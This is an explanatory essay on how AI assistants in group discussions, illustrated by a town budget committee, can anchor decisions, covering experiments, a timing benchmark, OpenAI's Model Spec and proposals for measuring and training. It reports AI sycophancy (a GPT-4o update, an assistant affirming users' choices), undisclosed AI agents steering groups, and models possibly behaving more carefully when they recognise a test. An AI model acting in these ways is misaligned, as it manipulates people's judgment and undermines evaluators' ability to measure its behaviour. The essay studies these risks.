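One dissenting adviser made people much better at resisting bad advice but slower to accept good advice, so the dissent did not raise the share of disagreements that people ended up getting right. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any prediction, and some people found such disagreements confusing. Adding an AI dissenter to the town's chat would therefore help most if the other assistants were often wrong.

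In another part of the study, Tsuchiya and Baba presented the three advisers in a more human-like way. On average, this did not change how well people did or increase the pressure to conform.

Participants in both experiments stated an opinion before the AI advisers spoke, as supporters of waiting recommend, but many still gave way when the advisers all agreed. A firmly held view may protect people from this influence better than one they typed a minute earlier. Johnson and colleagues, who studied the voice assistant Lisa, suggest designs that encourage people to develop a stance before the AI joins them.

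### When AI agents make up part of the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed AI agents with people in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs, described the same abstract figure and then saw each other's description. Nobody told them what to call it, so any common description had to spread from pair to pair. The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

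With three agents, the group's final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than with none. With eight agents they were 23 per cent less alike, and with twelve, 14.5 per cent less. With eighteen, agreement was strong again, but the people had mostly adopted the agents' way of describing the figure. A group led by people talked about a sitting rabbit, while one led by agents listed triangles and squares.

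Most of these mixtures seem to have had only one group, so some of the differences between them may reflect who happened to take part. The game also rewarded people for matching each other and had no correct answer, so it shows more about how a group might settle on the headings for a budget than about how it would judge the cost of a roof.

People resisted the agents at first. When they looked back at sample rounds, people in groups where at most half the members were agents were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with eighteen agents, people were more willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, although they agreed less with the final description. They may have gone along with the agents because the agents' way of speaking had become the usual one.

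The agents had this influence without speaking first. Their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less than people's did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick more closely to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, but the agents influenced its concepts more. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model of anchoring, a member who never revised a figure gained influence in a similar way.

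The influence also depended on the model. When the researchers replaced the eight agents' model with a smaller one from the same family, the agents shaped the group's descriptions less, and the group agreed about as much as groups with few agents did. The smaller model's descriptions were also less consistent. This suggests that experiments with older models could understate the influence of newer ones, though it is a single comparison in one kind of game.

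### When people do not know who is an AI

An assistant's messages in a team channel normally carry its name, but an AI account in a public thread may look like anyone else's. To test whether people can tell the difference, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in text chats of three and afterwards asked 786 people about their teammates. People identified 32 per cent of the AI agents as AI, but they also said that 28 per cent of the humans were AI, so they did no better than chance. They relied on poor guides such as fast replies and fluent or scripted language.

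In the plastic pollution experiment, by contrast, 64 per cent of people who saw the unlabelled ideas correctly guessed that they came from an AI. Those people judged finished paragraphs from GPT-4, which may be easier to recognise than short messages in an ongoing conversation.

AI teammates can change a discussion even when people don't detect them. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 905 people in three-person chats where one or two members might be supportive or contrarian AI agents. Each chat lasted ten minutes and dealt with a survival puzzle, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Supportive agents improved the quality of the discussion, while contrarian agents lowered it and left people feeling less safe to speak up. These effects did not depend on how well people detected the agents.

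An assistant that bluntly questions a group's early agreement may therefore discourage people. In the South Korean experiment, gentle counterarguments made junior members more comfortable, so tone probably matters. Neither study shows whether labeling the agents as AI would have changed their influence.

A label does not reliably reduce an AI's influence, and in the plastic pollution experiment the label increased it. The clearer benefit of a label is that it helps people count how many independent opinions they have heard. If three members of a thread support spending half the money on the library and two of them are copies of one model, a reader needs to know that to weigh their agreement.

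### The comparison nobody has made

None of the experiments described here fully tests whether an early AI message influences a group more than a late one or a human one. Researchers would have to post the same message first or last, under an AI's name or a person's, in groups that talk and then decide.

| Experiment | AI involved | Compared early with late | Same words under different names | People worked in groups |
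|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, plastic pollution | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, "AI" or "others" | No |
| Wang and colleagues, product reviews | Amazon's AI summaries | Yes | No | No |
| Nahar and colleagues, fallacies | Comments written with AI help | No | Yes | No |
| La Scala and colleagues, brainstorming | A language model as a peer | No | No | Yes |
| Yan and Gurkan, energy drinks | A researcher posing as a chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |

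Qadir and Khan, who had their students think before consulting AI, call for systematic comparisons of AI used first, during the task, after a delay, repeatedly or last. The comparisons also need a human speaker, because without one researchers couldn't tell whether a large effect of going first had anything to do with AI.

In the earlier example of path dependence, the committee gave the library 47,000 pounds when the assistant's message came first and 35,000 when it came last. Suppose the identical message from a well-informed colleague led to 45,000 and 37,000. The advantage of going first is 12,000 pounds for the assistant and 8,000 for the colleague, so the part that belongs to AI is

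(47,000 − 35,000) − (45,000 − 37,000) = 4,000 pounds.

Most of what looked like the assistant's influence would then be the ordinary advantage of speaking first.

Testing whether speaking first helps an AI more than a human takes a much larger sample than testing whether speaking first helps at all. Suppose the sums that similar committees choose typically vary by 15,000 pounds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average advantage of going first, which is 10,000 pounds in this example, researchers would need about 70 committees. To have the same chance of detecting the extra 4,000 pounds that going first gives an AI over a human, they would need about 1,760 five-person committees, or 8,800 people. This may be one reason why so many researchers test people individually rather than in groups.

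The message would also have to be believable from either source. If it ran to 500 words and appeared within seconds, few people would think a colleague had typed it. A short message would solve that problem but lose some of the prominence that real assistants gain by writing at length.

An assistant that speaks last does not usually write what it would have written first, and even a perfect version of this experiment would miss that difference. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole 97 pounds to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with people who had already chosen an amount, it suggested less than 40 pounds on average, and it affirmed what they were doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. An assistant may therefore propose something far from what any committee member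 would have chosen if it speaks first, but repeat the members' own opinion if it speaks last. To measure this effect, researchers would need a second experiment in which the assistant writes freely at each point.

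## What developers ask of assistants, and how training and tests could limit anchoring

When nobody scripts an assistant's messages, what it writes depends partly on the rules its developer trains it to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave in ChatGPT and in products that other companies build on them. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend.

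### What the Model Spec asks of a model

Human agency is the value that matters most for the town committee. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against models that decide for themselves what a person "really" wants or what society should choose in the future. The model may point out consequences people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

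Under this rule, the assistant could tell the committee that the footbridge will close without 25,000 pounds, and could propose a split if the chair asks for one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear, which matters if the chair hints at an answer when asking.

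A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the August version and describes several rules that would affect a group discussion. The model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, so it should respect the committee's custom if the newest member always speaks first. Where several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them, it should briefly explain the trade-offs. It should also distinguish what people said from what it inferred. A facilitator that followed this rule would not turn "Maybe 80,000 for the library?" into a full proposal with 10,000 pounds each for the park and the roads.

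The rule against answering a request for help with an unwanted lecture also makes guidance harder. A chair who asks for a split may feel lectured if the assistant replies with five questions about the members' priorities.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding, because ordering at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would take it too far. Suppose the town committee agreed in January that the assistant would hold back its proposal until all five members had written theirs. If the chair asks for a split in March, the assistant could ask whether the committee wants to make an exception. Unlike the user, who made the rule about sweets and can drop it, the chair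 would be dropping a rule that protects the other four members.

OpenAI's system for ranking instructions does not clearly settle who may do that. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own firm rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then those from users. A later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level. Mowshowitz found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Suppose all five members count as users. If one writes "please wait until we've all posted" and the chair then asks how to split the money, the chair's message might prevail because it comes later. In the opposite order, the request to wait prevails. But OpenAI also wanted the model to assume, where plausible, that earlier context still applies, so the request to wait might still hold even if the chair's message comes later. The committee could avoid the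 question by having whoever sets up its software write the rule, since a developer's instruction outranks a user's.

The Spec ranks guidelines below users' instructions and treats them as defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI could make asking for members' views first one of these guidelines. An assistant would then do so by default when a committee discusses a budget, but not when someone asks what time the library closes.

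The 2025 version also ruled out using OpenAI's models for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes", and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed. They would cover a campaign that used the assistant to push a thousand towns towards spending on libraries, but they apply less clearly if the assistant favours libraries without anyone planning it.

Taken together, the rules favour telling people what they need to know, helping them think about it and leaving the choice to them. This is closest to the view that an assistant should begin with facts, but it also includes parts of the case for guidance. The rules give less support to waiting, because a model would need a reason, such as an instruction from the committee, to withhold an answer the chair had requested. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

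### Rules and character

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that describes the character it wants the model to have. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks the Spec's October revision widened the difference.

An emphasis on character does not by itself favour any of the three views. A considerate colleague who had read the surveyor's report would mention the footbridge immediately, but might keep quiet about the library until a nervous new member had spoken. If Claude behaves like that colleague, its timing will depend on how well it understands the people in the chat, including what they have not said.

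A rule is easier to check than judgment, since anyone can count messages to see whether an assistant waited for three of the five members to speak before proposing a budget. But if two members are on holiday and a third never reads the chat, the assistant may wait indefinitely. Judgment could handle that case better, though a developer would have to study many conversations to tell whether it was good. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Tag is more specific than an appeal to character. It reserves short replies for answers that are verifiable and new to the channel, which fits the view that an assistant should supply facts early.

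### When models choose to speak

Either approach requires a model that can recognise a good moment to speak. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested this with PITCH, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) built from real conversations. They recruited 89 people, many from universities, and put them into groups of two to four. Each group chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either planning a trip or event or discussing a research question.

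Afterwards, participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as a price or an explanation of a term. For each message, every group member then chose the best turn (one person's contribution to the chat) to insert it after and marked the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or indicated that the message should not appear at all. They could revise these choices after seeing one another's. The 35 conversations yielded 384 messages and 1,091 judgments about timing.

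The participants all chose the same ideal turn for 30 per cent of the messages, but for 77 per cent there was at least one turn they all found acceptable.

Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models, some of them in more than one configuration. In the live version of the test, a model had one message to deliver and saw the conversation one turn at a time. After each turn it decided whether to post the message, which it could not take back. In other versions, it saw the next five turns before each decision, or the whole conversation. For comparison, 56 people who had not been in the conversations did the live version with some of the messages.

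| Who chose the moment | Matched at least one participant's ideal turn | Fell within at least one participant's acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models that could see five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models that could see the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| A turn picked at random | 3.7% | 25.5% |

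The models' main mistake was speaking too soon. When they decided in real time whether to speak, they posted 46.4 per cent of their messages before any participant's acceptable window had opened, and only 1.0 per cent after every window had closed. Lay people were too early 39.7 per cent of the time. On average, the models spoke about 27 per cent of the way through a conversation, while participants preferred about halfway.

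Individual models differed widely from the average. The best in the live test, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal turn 32.8 per cent of the time, which was better than the lay people did. The worst, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, matched one 6.2 per cent of the time. The lay people's lead over the average model was small, and they judged only 192 placements.

Thirteen of the models showed their reasoning, which Wang and colleagues had another AI model classify. When a model chose to speak, its reasoning cited only the message's relevance in 92.8 per cent of cases. In another 7.0 per cent, the reasoning included an argument that the present moment was suitable, and in 0.14 per cent it compared speaking now with waiting. The test itself may partly explain this, since a model that has to answer yes or no to a message at each turn may only check whether the message fits. Wang and colleagues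 suggest trying other prompts to find out.

In the town committee, an assistant that checks only for relevance will always answer first, because a proposed split is relevant as soon as the chair asks for one. A short fixed delay might not help much, since seeing five turns ahead raised the models' accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Five messages could include one from each committee member, but they could also all come from the chair.

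### Why welcome messages can still anchor

PITCH measures whether people would have welcomed a message at a particular point in a conversation. It cannot measure how the message would have affected their decision, because participants chose where to put it after the conversation had ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences cannot establish whether a live message would improve a discussion, since it might change everything that follows.

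People may even welcome a message most when it has the most influence. Suppose the committee has talked for ten minutes, nobody has named a figure and everyone is tired. A proposal of 50,000 pounds for the library would be a relief, and the members might accept it with little argument. If the same proposal came before they had begun, they might be annoyed and ignore it. The later proposal would score better in a test of timing, but it would also do more to determine the budget. People can also prefer an assistant that steers them, as participants in the DeepMind charity study preferred the facilitators that wrote the most.

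The messages in PITCH were also less likely to anchor a group than a proposed budget would be. They contained facts, and their writers meant them to help. They were still prominent, with a median length of 67 words, compared with 10 for the median conversation turn. The groups were small and consisted mostly of equals, so the benchmark cannot show how timing matters when one member is the others' boss.

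A bad score on PITCH doesn't prove that an assistant anchors people, either. If the assistant mentions hotel prices before anyone has thought about where to stay, the group may forget them. The benchmark is useful for finding assistants that interrupt, but measuring anchoring requires watching what groups decide.

### A direct test

Researchers could measure anchoring by giving similar committees different openings at random. In half of the committees, the assistant opens by proposing 60 per cent of the money for the library. In the other half, it proposes 20 per cent. The two messages should be equally long, confident and well argued. Suppose the first set of committees ends up giving the library 44 per cent on average and the second set gives it 32 per cent. The anchoring index is the difference between the final answers divided by the difference between the openings:

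(44 − 32) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.30.

An index of 0 means the opening figure made no difference on average. An index of 1 means the final answers differ by as much as the openings did, as they would if every committee adopted the assistant's figure.

Some of the 0.30 may reflect the arguments in the messages. To separate the effect of order, other committees receive the same two messages after every member has stated a view, with enough time left to discuss them. If those committees give the library 40 and 36 per cent, the index for late messages is 0.10, and the excess due to order is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. On a budget of 100,000 pounds, the choice of message shifts 12,000 pounds when the assistant speaks first and 4,000 when it speaks last, so order accounts for 8,000.

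The excess shows path dependence, but whether the anchoring is undue depends on what the evidence supports. Researchers could test how much the evidence matters by attaching a roofer's quotation to the proposal in half of the committees and giving the rest no evidence. If the index is about 0.30 in both groups, the members are responding to the number, not the quotation.

The test should also include committees with no assistant. Suppose these committees give the library 35 per cent. The high opening would then have moved committees 9 points out of a possible 25, or 36 per cent of the way, and the low one 3 points out of 15, or 20 per cent. The single index of 0.30 does not show this difference, which would matter if the assistant usually proposes high figures.

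The committees without an assistant also help estimate how much an assistant would steer decisions in ordinary use, when it writes its own proposals. If it typically suggests 50 per cent for the library and committees alone would choose 35, an index of 0.30 implies a shift of about 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points, or 4,500 pounds per town. With the same index, an assistant whose proposals had no consistent lean would shift the average little, but it could still move each committee a long way.

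The test needs many people. If similar committees' choices typically vary by 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 50 committees for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between final averages of 44 and 32 per cent. They would need about 440 committees, or 2,200 people, to detect the excess due to order, and about 7,000 committees to distinguish an excess of 0.05 from zero. Researchers could therefore use a test of realistic size to detect a large order effect, but not to show that an assistant has none.

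Researchers should also ask each member privately what they would have chosen. If the committees' decisions give an index of 0.30 and the private answers give 0.15, about half the effect comes from members who went along with a figure they did not accept.

The index works only for openings that contain a number. If the assistant opens with a question, researchers have nothing to divide by and can only compare the final sums under different wordings.

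### What to measure besides the index

Members should move towards a figure from a better-informed assistant, so a low index is not always good. Researchers can check whether the movement helps by using questions with known answers and giving some groups a correct opening figure and others a wrong one. Suppose groups using one assistant move 60 per cent of the way to a correct figure and 10 per cent of the way to a wrong one, while groups using another move 35 per cent of the way to both. The average pull is 35 per cent for each assistant, but the first is much more useful, perhaps because it gives reasons members can check.

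To measure diversity, researchers can count the options members discuss before they decide, and note whether anyone suggests saving some of the money. They should also compare committees. If the assistant gives every committee the same opening proposal and each moves 30 per cent of the way towards it, the typical variation between their choices falls from 15 points to 10.5. No single committee would notice this, but the towns would have less varied budgets to learn from.

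Researchers can measure how much members disclose by giving the group a hidden profile, then recording how many of the private facts members mention and whether each comes up before the group starts to settle on a choice. They should measure accuracy separately, because the AI facilitator in the city task got people to mention more facts without leading them to better choices.

These measures will sometimes conflict. An assistant that opens with a good proposal might improve the committee's estimate of the bridge's cost but lead it to consider fewer options. That could be a good tradeoff when a bridge is about to close, but a bad one when the town is deciding what purpose its park should serve.

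### Why simulated groups are not enough

A developer could use an AI model to simulate all five members of the committee and run thousands of meetings overnight. This would be an easy way to find obvious faults, such as an assistant that proposes a budget before it has read the chair's question, and it could help researchers choose which openings to test with people.

Results from simulated groups would be poor evidence about how people respond. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that synthetic group conversations do not resemble human ones, and they used real conversations partly because simulations may lose features of how people talk. In research described earlier, groups of models also began with much less varied opinions than human groups. If simulated members nearly agree at the start, there is less disagreement for the assistant's opening to suppress. If they run on the same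 model as the assistant, they may accept its proposal because they make the same mistakes.

Simulated members also have no neighbours who use the park and no reason to fear the chair. Researchers can write these details into the members' instructions, but the simulation then mostly shows how the model predicts such a person would behave. Before trusting the simulated index, researchers would have to show that it matches the index from human committees, even when the assistant or the topic changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that simulation could help study repeated interruptions as models get better at reproducing realistic group conversations.

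An assistant may recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in a real meeting. The new Model Spec partly addresses this problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task appears to be an evaluation, because consistent behaviour makes safety easier to measure. Researchers could check for consistency by comparing how the assistant behaves in the test with how it behaves in ordinary channels whose members have agreed to take part.

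### Why approval may reward steering

Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences. In a common method, people compare two replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well with that model. This works when people can recognise a good reply, but they have trouble noticing how a reply influences them. In the experiment with Amazon's review summaries, people often failed to notice which text had influenced them most.

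Approval can be a result of anchoring. Suppose four members of the committee want to give the library 30,000 pounds and the fifth wants 60,000, and each would approve any proposal within 10,000 pounds of their own figure. If the assistant suggested 50,000 and they judged it by their original figures, only the fifth member would approve. But if reading the proposal moved each member's figure halfway towards it, the four would want 40,000 and the fifth 55,000, so all five would approve. A developer who collected ratings after the discussion would conclude that the whole committee liked the proposal.

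Training also depends on who gives the rating. If only the person who asked the question can press the thumbs-up button, training will favour replies that please that person, who in most committees is the chair. Averaging all five members' ratings would be fairer, but it would not fix the problem in the example, where everyone approves.

A written rule does not guarantee that training will produce the right behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, even though the Model Spec prohibited this. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Spec. A similar test could check whether an assistant asked for members' views before making a proposal. Finding out whether asking changed the budget would require looking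 at the groups' decisions.

### What training could reward instead

Developers could reward an assistant for waiting until most members have stated a view, but the assistant could then earn the reward by never speaking. In PITCH, participants wanted a message left out altogether in only 44 of 1,091 judgments, so permanent silence would usually have been wrong. The training would also have to reward the assistant for eventually sharing what it knows, and allow it to share urgent facts early.

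Wang and colleagues call for assistants that explicitly compare speaking now with waiting. Suppose telling the committee about the footbridge is worth 10 points now and 12 after everyone has written down a figure, because members will then have their own views to revise. If there is a one in four chance that the committee will finish before the assistant speaks, waiting is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9 points, so the assistant should speak now. If the chance is one in ten, waiting is worth 10.8 points, so it should wait. The point values are invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate them. But the calculation includes the chance that the committee finishes first, which was missing from almost all of the models' reasoning in PITCH.

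Researchers have built datasets to train or test models on when to speak. According to Wang and colleagues, these typically mark a single correct moment, often in synthetic or partly synthetic conversations. Their own data records a range of acceptable moments, so it could support better training. But a model trained on it would learn when people welcome a message, which is a different goal from leaving their judgment independent.

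Training could also reward an assistant for asking members what they think before it answers. The reward should depend on what the question brings out, such as a fact that nobody had mentioned. Otherwise the assistant may learn to ask "What does everyone think?" before every reply, even when the question is a simple factual one, such as when a place opens.

Ranges are another possibility. In place of 48,000 pounds for the roof, the assistant could write that it will probably cost between 40,000 and 56,000. If training rewards ranges for containing the right answer, the assistant can always succeed by giving very wide ones, so the score has to penalise width too. For a range that should contain the answer 80 per cent of the time, a standard penalty is

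width + 10 × (distance by which the answer falls outside the range).

If the roof turns out to cost 52,000 pounds, a range of 40,000 to 56,000 has a penalty of 16,000. A range of 47,000 to 49,000 is narrower but misses by 3,000, so its penalty is 2,000 for the width plus 30,000 for the miss, or 32,000 in total. Over many questions, an assistant minimises this penalty by giving ranges that honestly reflect its uncertainty. The method needs a correct answer, so it can score an estimate of the roof's price but not a judgement about how much the town should value its library. A range can also still anchor the group, because members may argue about where to settle between 40,000 and 56,000 without asking whether they need a new roof.

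A developer can score stated confidence in a similar way, penalising an assistant more for a wrong answer given with 95 per cent confidence than for one given with 60 per cent. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, highly confident individuals could draw a group's opinions together, so an assistant that expresses appropriate doubt may have less undue influence. The doubt has to be specific to be useful. Members know what to check if the assistant says "I haven't seen the insurance policy, which might cover the roof", but not if it only warns that AI can make mistakes. The assistant should also sound confident when it has good reason to be, as when it reports the surveyor's finding about the bridge.

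For questions of value, training could reward an assistant for describing what different priorities would lead to, without ranking the priorities. Raters who prefer the library and raters who prefer the park could both judge whether the assistant described their side fairly. This would catch a bias that only one group shares, but not one that both groups take for granted.

Although rewarding a low excess due to order would be the most direct approach, the measure is better suited to a final test than to regular training, because a single estimate takes hundreds of committees. The reward would also favor an assistant that writes only vague remarks, since these influence nobody, early or late, and so produce an excess of zero. In the final test, a developer would compare several trained versions and reject any that score low on accuracy.

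Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from experiments that changed an assistant's instructions or when it spoke. These experiments show which behaviors might be worth training, but not that training would reliably produce them.

| What the assistant would do | What researchers have tested | What it might cost in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before giving its view | With a voice assistant that waited for an invitation, people often came up with ideas first; the effect on decisions is unclear | Members may settle the question before they hear a fact they need |
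| Ask for people's views first | Private AI questions led to better-argued discussions, but the groups had no decision to make | A slower answer, and irritation when the question is simple |
| Start with facts and leave out the proposal | Early facts led to better rankings than late ones in the energy drink experiment | Members have to work out a budget themselves |
| Give a range | Apparently untested as a way to reduce anchoring in groups | Less use to a committee that needs one figure |
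| State its uncertainty | Tests of confidence used pairs of answers and simulated groups | Members may dismiss a warning that is correct |
| Describe what different priorities imply | Apparently untested as a training reward for group discussions | A longer message, and no recommendation for a chair who wants one |

The person who asked often has to wait longer or do more work, while the benefits go to the other members or to the town. That person's ratings will therefore tend to understate the benefits. A developer could let the whole group choose a setting before anyone knows whose proposal it will delay, and train the assistant to keep to it even when the chair is in a hurry.
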